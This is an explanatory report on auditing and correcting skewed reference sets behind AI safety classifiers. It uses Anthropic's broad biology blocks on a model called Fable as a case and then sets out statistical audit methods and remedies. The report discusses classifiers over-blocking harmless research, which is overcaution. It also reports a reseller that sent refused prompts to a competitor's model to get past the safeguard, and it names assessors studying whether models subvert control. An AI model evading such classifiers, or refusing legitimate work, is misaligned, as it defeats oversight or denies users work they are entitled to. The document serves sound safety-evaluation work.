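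Other details were more informative. One grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

Concealment can also be a reaction to earlier blocks. In the first case, the developer of a platform that resold access to scientists thought these customers disliked the classifier's interruptions, and so built a system that sent refused prompts to a competitor's model. A scientist whose harmless requests keep getting blocked has a motive to use such a service, or to word the next request vaguely. A monitor that treats this behaviour as suspicious could penalise people for reacting to its own mistakes.

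The classifiers may also have missed some of these cases. They let through an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, and most of the work on toxins. Anthropic says it intended the toxin result, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds. None of the biology cases involved Fable, which has broader safeguards. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work.

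Anthropic adds what it learns from such investigations to its safeguards. If it used only the suspicious projects as training examples, it could skew the next reference set against virology grant applications, and perhaps against the writing habits of scientists from certain countries. The ordinary civilian projects from the same 30-day search would make good contrast examples. The report does not explain which cases, if any, enter the training data.

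The search also covered only one group of institutions. Without a similar search of American and European laboratories, nobody can tell whether dual-use research is unusually common among the institutions that Anthropic examined.

### The dispute over blocking whole subjects

Anthropic defends blocking broadly on the grounds that missing a dangerous request could do far more harm than flagging a harmless one. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such misuse could be catastrophic. A harmless user who gets flagged still receives an answer from a capable model. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that users in every other field would have lost out.

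If all of this is true, a very high number of false flags can be justified. In the example with five attackers and 5,000 harmless people, blocking breaks even when a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false flag. A weapon that killed thousands of people would do far more harm than that, so the block would be justified if it was likely to prevent the attack.

But a block prevents only the harm that the attacker could not have caused with another model's help. If blocking Fable reduced the expected damage from each attacker by a tenth, the break-even point would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The threat report contains evidence on both sides. Classifiers limited one bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave much less help, but the reseller platform sent refused requests elsewhere.

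Researchers reply that Anthropic underestimates the harm false flags do. Patro found that they made Fable not useful for research-level computer science. In medicine, a weaker answer could delay a treatment, and Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. Blocking whole subjects mostly burdens the people best able to use the model to do that good.

People also disagree about who should make these decisions. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that companies are making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight. Publishing the four security categories lets outsiders criticise Anthropic's choices but not take part in making them.

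The argument about delay is Anthropic's strongest, because a biologist whose requests fall back is no worse off than if the company had delayed Fable. But the same reasoning would justify any number of false flags, including those caused by a carelessly assembled reference set. It supports releasing a model with safeguards that are broad for a short time, but not keeping them broad after that. Anthropic narrowed the biology block after 59 days, and Fable was available for about 40 of them.

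Anthropic says Fable 5.2 offers the same protection with 55% fewer blocks. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added little or no safety, although the company may have been unable to tell in advance which ones. Its blocks on professional biology, however, are intentional. Improving the reference set will not remove them, so researchers who need the full model have to apply through a verification programme.

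## How to audit a reference set and its classifier

When a classifier often flags one group's harmless messages, the cause may be skew, a safety margin, a broad policy or a real difference in risk, since all four can produce the same refusals. In the procedure below, the auditor examines the reference set, tests whether it causes the flags, tests the finished classifier and then checks live traffic. A developer can carry out every step, but outsiders can usually do only the fourth step.

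| Step | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance | Records where examples came from and who labelled them | Established for datasets in general; a record for every example is a proposal |
| 2. Counts | Counts examples by source, dialect, topic and label, and compares features with labels | Established; the style-only classifier is a proposal |
| 3. Retraining | Changes one part of the set, retrains and compares the flags | Established in research |
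| 4. Testing | Uses paired inputs, contrast examples and subgroup measures | Established |
| 5. Live use | Samples real traffic, studies appeals and estimates rates for groups | Random sampling is established; the rest is a proposal |

"Established" means that researchers have published and used the method. The proposals apply ordinary statistics to safety classifiers and are not yet accepted practice.

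### Recording where the examples came from

Two documentation standards cover most of what an auditor needs to know about a dataset. One is the data statement, which Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposed to deal with systems built on language from some populations and used on others. Bender (2020) lists its parts, including the reason for choosing the texts, the language variety, the demographics of speakers and annotators, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. An appendix covers provenance. Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) is a guide to the format.

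The other standard is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It groups its questions by stage: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The paper advises developers to read all the questions before collecting data, to catch problems early. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) restates the questions, which include who collected the data and whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by race or gender.

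A data statement is more useful for questions about dialect, and a datasheet for questions about how a developer found and processed the examples. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation for public datasets covers their uses most fully and their collection and processing least, often with no information on those two stages.

Both standards describe a dataset as a whole. A reference set that combines thirty collections also needs a record for each example, because the average can hide a single bad source. The table lists five proposed fields.

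| Field for each example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original collection and version | One collection dominates after repeated reuse |
| How the developer found it (keyword search, user report, earlier flag, random sample) | A search term or an older classifier created the link with harm |
| Who or what wrote it | Outsiders imitated a dialect, or one language model's habits recur |
| Each annotator's rating, and the policy in force | A majority vote hid a disagreement, or the label is out of date |
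| Later changes, such as translation or paraphrase | The developer disguised only the harmful examples |

The policy field matters most in fast-moving subjects such as the search for software flaws, where a correct label can soon go out of date. Developers can easily fill in all five fields when they collect an example, but sometimes can't reconstruct them later.

### Counting features against labels

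The auditor next tags the examples by source, dialect, topic and label, and counts them. Speakers of each dialect should check at least a sample of the dialect tags, because automatic tools rely partly on disguised swear words. The auditor then calculates each feature's likelihood ratio.

The ratio needs a confidence interval. In the earlier example, where the feature d had a ratio of 30, the 95% interval is about 24 to 38. If only 3 of the 1,000 harmful examples and 5 of the 9,000 harmless ones contained d, the ratio would be 5.4, but the interval would run from about 1.3 to 23. An auditor who checks every word must also allow for chance. Of 20,000 words with no real connection to the label, about 1,000 would pass a test at the 5% level, so the auditor needs to apply a stricter test or have someone review the list of suspicious words.

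In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked how features correlated with labels in two widely used training sets for guard models. They found a surface feature that appeared almost only with one label, and showed that guard models trained on those sets relied on it.

You can often find the source of a misleading ratio of harmful to harmless examples by counting each source separately. For instance, a developer might have combined a mostly harmful red-team collection with mostly harmless ordinary chat logs.

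| Source | Harmful examples with d | Harmless examples with d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team collection | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 1 |
| Chat logs | 2 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 1 |
| Both together | 182 of 1,000 | 218 of 10,000 | 8.3 |

Within each source, d is no evidence of harm, but it looks like strong evidence in the combined set because it is common in red-teamers' texts and red-teamers supplied nine-tenths of the harmful examples. Every label may be correct, so relabelling would not help. The developer needs more harmless texts written the way red-teamers write.

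Counting features one at a time misses combinations of them. One proposal is to train a small classifier on style alone, using text length, punctuation, spelling and common words such as "the" and "never". If it predicts the labels of new examples much better than chance, the two halves of the set differ in style, and the full classifier can rely on that difference. The test doesn't identify the responsible feature, but it takes minutes and can show that a closer search is worthwhile.

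None of these counts can prove skew. That requires the ratio in real use, which the auditor can estimate only from live traffic.

### Retraining to test the cause

A developer can test whether part of a reference set causes false flags by changing that part, retraining the classifier and running the old and new classifiers on the same test messages. Each change needs a control, because almost any change to the training data will alter some flags.

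| Change | Control |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspect source | Remove the same number of harmful and harmless examples at random |
| Add harmless examples that contain the feature | Add the same number of random harmless examples |
| Have speakers of the dialect, or experts in the subject, relabel the examples | Have new annotators from the original pool relabel them |

Jigsaw's researchers used the second control for the word "gay" and found that the targeted passages had helped but the extra volume had not. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) similarly compared models trained on comments without bias about particular groups with a model whose training set had that bias.

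Retraining can also shift everyone's scores, for example when added harmless texts lower the harmful share of the set. False flags could then fall for every group at the old threshold while the classifier missed more harm. To remove this effect, the developer can reset each version's threshold so that all versions miss the same share of harmful test messages, and then compare false flags. The developer also needs to train each version several times from different random starting points, because the differences between two corrections in *Not Safe for All* were smaller than the variation between runs.

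If false flags fall when the developer removes a source but not when they remove examples at random, that source contributed to them. If removing the source changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The underlying language model may have learned the association before it was trained on any safety examples, or another source may contain the same skew. The latter is common because datasets borrow from one another. If a developer removes WildJailbreak but keeps a dataset that copied from it, some of its examples remain, and the developer needs the provenance record to find them.

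Large guard models are expensive to retrain, so a developer could run the comparison on a small model from the same family and confirm the main result once at full size. The full-size check is worthwhile because networks of different depth rely on easy features to different extents.

### Paired inputs and McNemar's test

An auditor can test the finished classifier without the reference set. In a paired test, the auditor runs the classifier on pairs of requests that are the same except for one feature, such as dialect or the name of a group. The difference in how often the classifier flags each version measures the effect of that feature, separate from any difference in what the two groups talk about.

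How meaningful the result is depends on the quality of the pairs. Speakers of the dialect should write them. Half should start as real dialect messages rewritten in standard English, and the other half should start in standard English, so that any awkwardness from rewriting affects both versions equally. Versions in casual standard English and versions with random typos can serve as controls.

Suppose an auditor runs 400 harmless pairs through a guard model and gets these results.

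| | Standard version flagged | Standard version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version flagged | 100 | 30 |
| Dialect version passed | 10 | 260 |

The classifier flags 130 dialect versions (32.5%) and 110 standard ones (27.5%), a difference of 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 360 pairs whose two versions got the same result. If dialect had no effect, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

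(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand tries (p ≈ 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

An auditor who forgot the pairing and compared 130 of 400 with 110 of 400 as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.12 and might conclude there was no problem. Pairing removes the variation between requests, which is much larger here than the effect of dialect.

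The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Fifty pairs written by one person with the same dialect phrase provide much less evidence than fifty independent pairs. To account for this, the auditor can use a permutation test that randomly swaps the labels "dialect" and "standard", keeping each writer's pairs together so that they are all swapped or all left alone. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and counts how often a difference at least as large as the real one appears.

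The same test on harmful pairs measures missed harm, and its results are most informative alongside the false-flag results. If dialect raises false flags and lowers misses, the classifier generally gives dialect higher scores, much like applying a lower threshold to those users. If dialect raises both errors, the classifier is worse at distinguishing harmful from benign text in that dialect, and changing the threshold would only reduce one error by increasing the other.

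### Contrast examples and subgroup measures

An auditor can use paired inputs, which make the same request with a different feature, and contrast examples, which keep the feature but change the purpose. HateCheck has contrast examples for slurs, and XSTest has them for alarming verbs. An auditor will usually have to write new contrast examples for the population concerned, such as a genomics request about software alongside one about making a pathogen more dangerous. Sabadin and colleagues propose several rules for such tests. Native speakers should write or check the cases, some harmful cases should contain no alarming words, and cases for communities that mix languages or scripts should mix them too. The developer should keep the cases out of the training data and replace them regularly, because the words that accompany harm change quickly.

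*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines threshold-independent measures for larger collections of real messages. Three are versions of AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. The auditor divides the test texts into a subgroup, such as those in one dialect, and the background, which is everything else. The three measures differ in which of these groups the harmful and harmless texts come from.

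| Measure | Harmful text from | Harmless text from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier can't separate harm from harmless text within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless subgroup texts outscore harmful texts from elsewhere, so false flags are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Harmful subgroup texts score below harmless texts from elsewhere, so missed harm is likely |

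A small example shows how the measures differ. The scores are invented.

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Background, harmful | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |
| Subgroup, harmless | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 |
| Subgroup, harmful | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

Every harmful subgroup text outscores every harmless text, so the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. The BPSN AUC compares the second row with the third. The harmful text scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the value is 0.67. An auditor who calculated only the subgroup AUC would not see that no single threshold works for both groups. The AUC for all twelve texts is 0.92, and it would be closer to 1 if the subgroup were a small share of the test.

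A smaller shift can leave all three measures at 1. If the harmless subgroup texts scored 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, a threshold just below 0.50 would separate everything, but a developer who moved it to 0.38 for extra safety would flag two of those three texts and no harmless background text. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label:

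gap = ½ − chance that a random background text scores higher than a random subgroup text

The gap ranges from −0.5, when background texts always score higher, to 0.5, when subgroup texts always do. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. For the harmless texts in both versions of the example, the gap is 0.5. The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves, but that formula reverses the sign, so auditors should state which definition they use.

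Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on two public toxicity models from Perspective, using template sentences and a new collection of nearly 2 million comments, 450,000 of them annotated for the identities they mentioned. They stress that the measures assume reliable labels. If annotators marked harmless dialect as toxic, a classifier that repeats their mistake will do very well on the measures. The measures can also miss a subgroup whose scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same average.

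BPSN AUC can also be high when a classifier flags a subgroup's harmless texts far more often than the background's. This weakness matters more for guard models, which often run at very low false-positive rates. Suppose 1% of a subgroup's harmless texts score above all harmful background texts, and the other 99% score below all of them. The BPSN AUC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But if the background's false-positive rate is 0.05%, a harmless message from the subgroup is at least twenty times as likely to be flagged as one from the background. An audit should therefore also report both error rates at the threshold the developer uses.

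### How many test cases an audit needs

Comparing many groups can mislead, because the group that does worst in any test does so partly by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated classifiers with the same true error rate of 10% for every group and recorded the average gap between the best and worst observed rates.

| Groups compared | 50 cases per group | 100 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases | 800 cases |
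|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 points | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 points | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 points | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The figure for ten groups of 100 is easy to check. With 100 cases and a true rate of 10%, a group's observed rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a normal distribution are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the average gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is about 9.2 points. Quadrupling the number of cases in each group halves both the standard deviation and the gap.

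The usual way to express uncertainty, a bootstrap confidence interval made by resampling the test cases, fails for this gap. When the true gap was zero, the intervals never included it, because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead, which shuffles the results among the groups, keeps each group's size fixed, and measures how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

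In their own data, the larger Qwen3Guard model's false-positive rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst of eleven languages. Shuffling produced an average gap of 11.6 points, so there is no evidence that false-positive rates vary by language. Miss rates do vary by language, with a gap of 68.6 points when chance would produce about 23.5.

At a 10% error rate, an audit needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting that one group fares 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. It needs that many harmless texts and that many harmful ones for each topic it compares. It needs even more if cases share templates. The roughly 140 implicit-hate sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent cases. Because chance gaps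 shrink with the square root of the number of cases, those 140 sentences were only as informative as about 48 independent ones.

Classifiers that rarely flag harmless messages need far larger tests. Under the standard formula for comparing two groups, an auditor needs about 2,300 harmless messages from each group to detect a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the auditor needs about 47,000 from each. Few people will write that many test messages by hand, so at such low rates an auditor has to use real traffic or compare the classifier's scores instead of its flags.

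Comparing both error rates can also help explain an unequal result. Sabadin and colleagues found that, for the toxicity classifier, languages with more false flags tended to have fewer misses, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across the eleven languages. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold left French speakers with more missed hate and Portuguese speakers with more false flags. The correlation for the small Qwen3Guard was only −0.23, but this does not show that it classified the sentences better, because a classifier can also make its errors evenly across languages.

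### Sampling live traffic

Written tests can't show how often errors happen in ordinary use. To estimate how many flags are false, an auditor can have people read a random sample of flagged messages. In the earlier example with a million messages, 9,990 of the classifier's 10,940 flags were wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 457 mistakes. The auditor should mix in unflagged messages without telling the readers which are which, because readers who know may defer to the classifier.

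Missed harm is much harder to find. In the same example, only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged messages are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of about 0.5 harmful messages. Sampling more heavily from messages that scored close to the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 10,000 messages scored just below it, including 40 of the 50 missed ones. Reading a random 2,000 of these would turn up about 8 harmful messages, and multiplying by 5 gives an estimate of 40 for the group.

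That leaves 979,060 messages with low scores. If the auditor reads 2,000 of them and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. That is about 1,470 messages, more than the total number of harmful messages in the example. To lower that limit to 50 messages, the auditor would have to read about 59,000 messages and find nothing harmful. Harm that doesn't resemble the reference set tends to get low scores, so it is concentrated in the group where sampling is least likely to find it.

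Developers can add leads that don't depend on the classifier, such as user reports, tips from other companies, and messages that a second classifier, trained on different examples, labels differently. These leads also weaken the feedback loop in which a monitor keeps learning from its own flags. They can't replace a random sample, because nobody knows what share of all harm they cover. Sabadin and colleagues warn platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

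The samples provide the live-traffic ratio needed to calculate the skew. If d has a ratio of 30 in the reference set and 2 in properly weighted live traffic, the set overstates the ratio fifteenfold. With only a few dozen confirmed harmful messages, the estimate from traffic will be rough, but it can still distinguish 2 from 30.

### Appeals and estimates for groups

Appeals are an easy source of harmless examples but a poor measure of error rates. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. If half of those in A appeal but only a fifth of those in B do, and all the appeals succeed, the company overturns 50 suspensions in A and 40 in B. Counting successful appeals would then suggest that group B suffers fewer mistakes, when it suffers twice as many. People who write the company's main language less confidently, or who don't expect a fair hearing, may well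 appeal less often. A developer could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of suspensions, whether or not anyone appealed, and comparing the results between groups.

To compare groups, the auditor has to know which messages belong to which group, but most companies, for good reasons, don't record their users' race, first language or profession. Often the auditor doesn't need to know who the users are. If the concern is that a classifier reacts to a dialect or a subject, the auditor can tag a sample of messages using only their text, keep the totals and delete the tags.

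An auditor can avoid personal labels by rewriting real harmless messages in another dialect, scoring both versions offline, and applying McNemar's test. The content is realistic and the test keeps the strengths of pairing, but the rewriting still needs people who know the dialect.

When an automatic tool tags messages by dialect, its errors usually make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2% for dialect messages and 1% for others. If 70% of the messages the tool tags as dialect really are dialect, and so are 5% of the messages it doesn't tag, the observed rates will be 1.7% and 1.05%. Dividing the observed gap of 0.65 points by 0.65 (70% minus 5%) recovers the true gap of 1 point. This correction is valid only if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If disguised swear words cause errors in both, the tagging itself will create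 a gap. Comparing the tool's results with those from volunteers who describe their own background would help detect this.

### What outsiders can learn without the training set

An outsider can usually send messages to a product and see how it responds. That is enough to run paired tests, try contrast examples and measure error rates, and to calculate the subgroup measures if the service returns scores. An outsider can prove this way that a dialect or subject causes flags, but can't distinguish skew from a cautious threshold or a broad policy unless the developer has published the policy clearly enough to rule one out, as with the commit hashes.

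Realistic test messages are hard for one organisation to gather. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that several auditors each query a system with their own private messages and share only four numbers: how many messages they sent from each of two groups, and how many from each group the system flagged. Hospitals or laboratories could audit a classifier this way without revealing patients' questions or unpublished research.

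They then have to combine the numbers correctly. Suppose one laboratory finds that the classifier flagged 1 of 2 dialect messages and 20 of 400 standard ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. Another finds that it flagged 40 of 400 dialect messages and 0 of 2 standard ones, a difference of 10 points. Averaging the two differences gives 27.5 points, but adding up the counts first gives 41 of 402 against 20 of 402, a difference of about 5 points.

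Biswas and colleagues divided one collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors to show how unreliable small separate audits can be. When the auditors' shares were similar, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the shares were very uneven, that span grew to 1.81, and many auditors got the direction of the difference wrong.

Pooling also lets a dishonest participant protect the company under audit. With 20 honest auditors and a true difference of about 23 points between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims, two participants who invented their counts were enough to make the system look fair. The proposed defence runs the audit in rounds with a fixed number of queries and gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. It reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence.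 The defence assumes that the company treats audit queries like ordinary traffic, which may not hold for a misuse monitor, because an account that sends hundreds of borderline questions about viruses looks much like an attacker's.

Biswas and colleagues' measure counts correct flags as well as false alarms. An auditor who wants to measure only false alarms would have to restrict it to messages that the participants know to be harmless, which the method allows.

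### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work with internal information, which could in principle include reference sets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations as assessors.

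| Assessor | Company | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour by models in a large training run, and monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert their alignment or control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Internal tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training through model internals |

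OpenAI's four assignments are mainly about what its models do, whereas an audit of a reference set examines which of the company's customers its safety classifiers flag. The general terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) would allow such an audit, but someone would have to commission it first. Under those terms, assessors get what each evaluation needs, which can include training and evaluation data and monitoring systems.

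The current pilots are also narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working on subversion for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with selected models, tests and transcripts, and notes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce may request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. If a future assessor asked for a classifier's reference set under the same terms, the public would at least learn of a refusal.

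Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Those teams need to know whether classifiers stop attackers, so METR may be able to examine how Anthropic built the classifiers. But a risk assessment gives little reason to count false flags on biologists or dialect speakers, so that half of the audit could go undone even if METR can get the data.

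METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as training information can be. Both reasons apply to reference sets, since a collection of realistic requests for help with weapons is dangerous to publish and competitors could train on it.

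An assessor could report most of an audit's findings without publishing any examples. These include the ratio for each feature on a list agreed in advance, the false-positive rate for each group, and the change in flags after retraining. Even these figures carry some risk, since a table showing almost no harmful examples in a certain language would help an attacker choose which language to use. The assessor could publish the figures on false flags immediately and withhold those on missed harm until the developer has had a fixed period to fill the gap.

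## How to correct a skewed reference set

Depending on the fault, a developer who finds skew can change the examples, the way the classifier learns from them, the score at which it flags a message, or the set of people whose messages it checks.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | The harmless half of the set | Writers who know the dialect or subject | Too many make the feature look like a sign of safety |
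| Rebalanced sources | How much each source counts | A provenance record for every example | A few examples carry most of the weight |
| Adversarial training | What the network retains about a text | Dialect tags | Accuracy |
| Relabelling | The labels | Speakers of the dialect, or professionals | Harmful examples become harmless ones by mistake |
| Machine-written examples | The size and range of the set | A model that knows the dialect well | Caricature stands in for real usage |
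| Group thresholds | The score at which a group's messages are flagged | Knowledge of each user's group | Protection for the same group |
| Verified access | Who faces the strictest classifier | Proof of identity and of the work | Access for people without credentials |

### Adding and reweighting examples

Adding harmless examples is the most direct remedy when they are missing, but a developer can add too many. In the worked case, adding about 3,700 harmless examples containing d lowered its ratio from 30 to 1. If the developer added 9,000 instead, d would appear in 50% of the harmless examples and 30% of the harmful ones. The ratio would fall to 0.6, so d would lower a message's score, and an attacker could more easily get a harmful message past the classifier by using the spelling.

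The ratio of a feature's frequency in harmful examples to its frequency in harmless ones should match the ratio in live traffic. That ratio may be close to 1 for a regional spelling but is far higher for questions about dangerous viruses. The harmless examples added to correct the ratio should also resemble the messages that the classifier wrongly flags. Thousands of friendly greetings in a dialect would correct the ratio, but the classifier might still flag harmless jokes and arguments in that dialect.

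Reweighting requires no new text. The developer tells the training software to count some examples more heavily than others, which can work well when every source has plenty of both harmful and harmless examples. It works badly in the earlier example, where a red-team collection with 900 harmful and 100 harmless texts is combined with chat logs that have 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones. To remove the link between the red-teamers' style and harm, the developer would have to count each of the 100 harmless red-team texts 891 times. Those 100 texts would then make up 90% of the total weight of the harmless examples, and the classifier could memorise them. Adding new harmless texts in the red-teamers' style would be much safer.

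### Training methods that leave the labels alone

Adversarial training tries to stop a classifier from using dialect without changing any example. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used three networks. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier used the numbers to predict whether the tweet was abusive, and an adversary used them to guess whether it was in African American English (AAE). After ordinary training, the researchers alternated between two steps. They trained the adversary to guess better, then adjusted the encoder and classifier to reduce this sum:

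α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

The researchers set α to 0.05, which gave 95% of the weight to hiding the dialect. The table shows how often the classifier labeled harmless AAE tweets offensive or abusive. The Blodgett sample contains 20,000 tweets, all of which the researchers assumed were harmless.

| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
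|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets from the same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett sample | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | AAE tweets from the same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett sample | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% on Founta and from 91.9% to 90.7% on Davidson. The average F1 score rose slightly on both.

Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson collection to its test data. Annotators had labeled 97% of its AAE tweets harmful, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise of 4.3 points is about two tweets. That sample size can't explain the last row, where the small rise is about 130 tweets out of 20,000. A more likely reason is that dialect and label almost coincide in this collection. A network that hides one therefore loses much of its information about the other, and it has hardly any harmless AAE tweets to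 learn the difference from.

Even on the better collection, the method removed only part of the dialect signal. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 points. When training continued past six to eight rounds, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested two other approaches on the Founta collection, using a larger network. In debiased training, a simple model first learns to predict toxicity from a suspect feature alone, such as swear words or the estimated dialect. The developer then trains the full model alongside it, which encourages the full model to rely on other evidence, and discards the simple one. In data filtering, an algorithm keeps only a third of the examples. One algorithm, AFLite, drops examples that simple classifiers get right, since these may contain shortcuts.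 Another, DataMaps, sorts examples by how confident the model was in the recorded label during training, so a developer can keep only the hardest.

With debiased training, the classifier flagged 44% of harmless tweets containing swear words, down from 65%. But its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and it flagged 14% of harmless tweets mentioning a minority, up from 10%.

Filtering the set down to the easiest third of its examples raised the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.77. Yet the classifier trained on that third flagged slightly fewer harmless tweets with swear words. Counting features in a set doesn't reliably predict what a network will learn from it, which is a good reason to retrain and test after every correction.

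None of this helped much with dialect. The last column below shows the share of Black authors' tweets that each classifier flagged, divided by the share for white authors. These figures come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 score | Ratio of flags, Black to white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 92.3 | 1.74 |
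| Debiased training on dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 92.2 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9 | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 91.6 | 1.53 |

Keeping the hardest third of the training data improved the F1 score and reduced false flags on African American English (AAE), but it worsened the ratio between Black and white authors. AFLite did no better on that ratio than keeping a random third. Only relabelling clearly improved both measures.

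Both studies tested classifiers built for tweets and predate today's guard models. HaloGuard's developers and Anthropic have since changed the data instead, by pairing harmful topics with harmless ones and rewriting the rules for biology. Those changes concern subjects and vocabulary, so they are weak evidence about dialect. A current guard model, which starts out far more capable with language, might respond to adversarial training better or worse than the older classifiers did.

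### Relabelling

Debiased training and filtering mostly treat the labels as correct. If annotators marked harmless AAE as abusive, the data links the dialect to harm, and a training method has to stop the network from learning a pattern that its training examples support. Relabelling corrects the labels that create this false link, which is why Zhou and colleagues found it more promising.

In a trial of automatic relabeling, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 four sample translations and had it translate tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English. In one tweet, "forget about yo ass" became "forget about you". If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, the researchers changed the label. This affected 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%.

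The researchers read 50 of the changed tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. If that share holds for all 954, about 150 of the new labels are wrong, and each trains the classifier to let a harmful tweet through. The procedure could only change labels from harmful to harmless, so false flags were almost certain to drop. As a control, the researchers could relabel 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as harmless, which would show how much of the drop came from the translations.

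For real-world use, Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts. The earlier study of annotators' attitudes suggests that race is a poor substitute for knowledge of the dialect. Garg and colleagues note that telling annotators who wrote a message can help them understand a seemingly offensive term, but can also trigger their prejudices.

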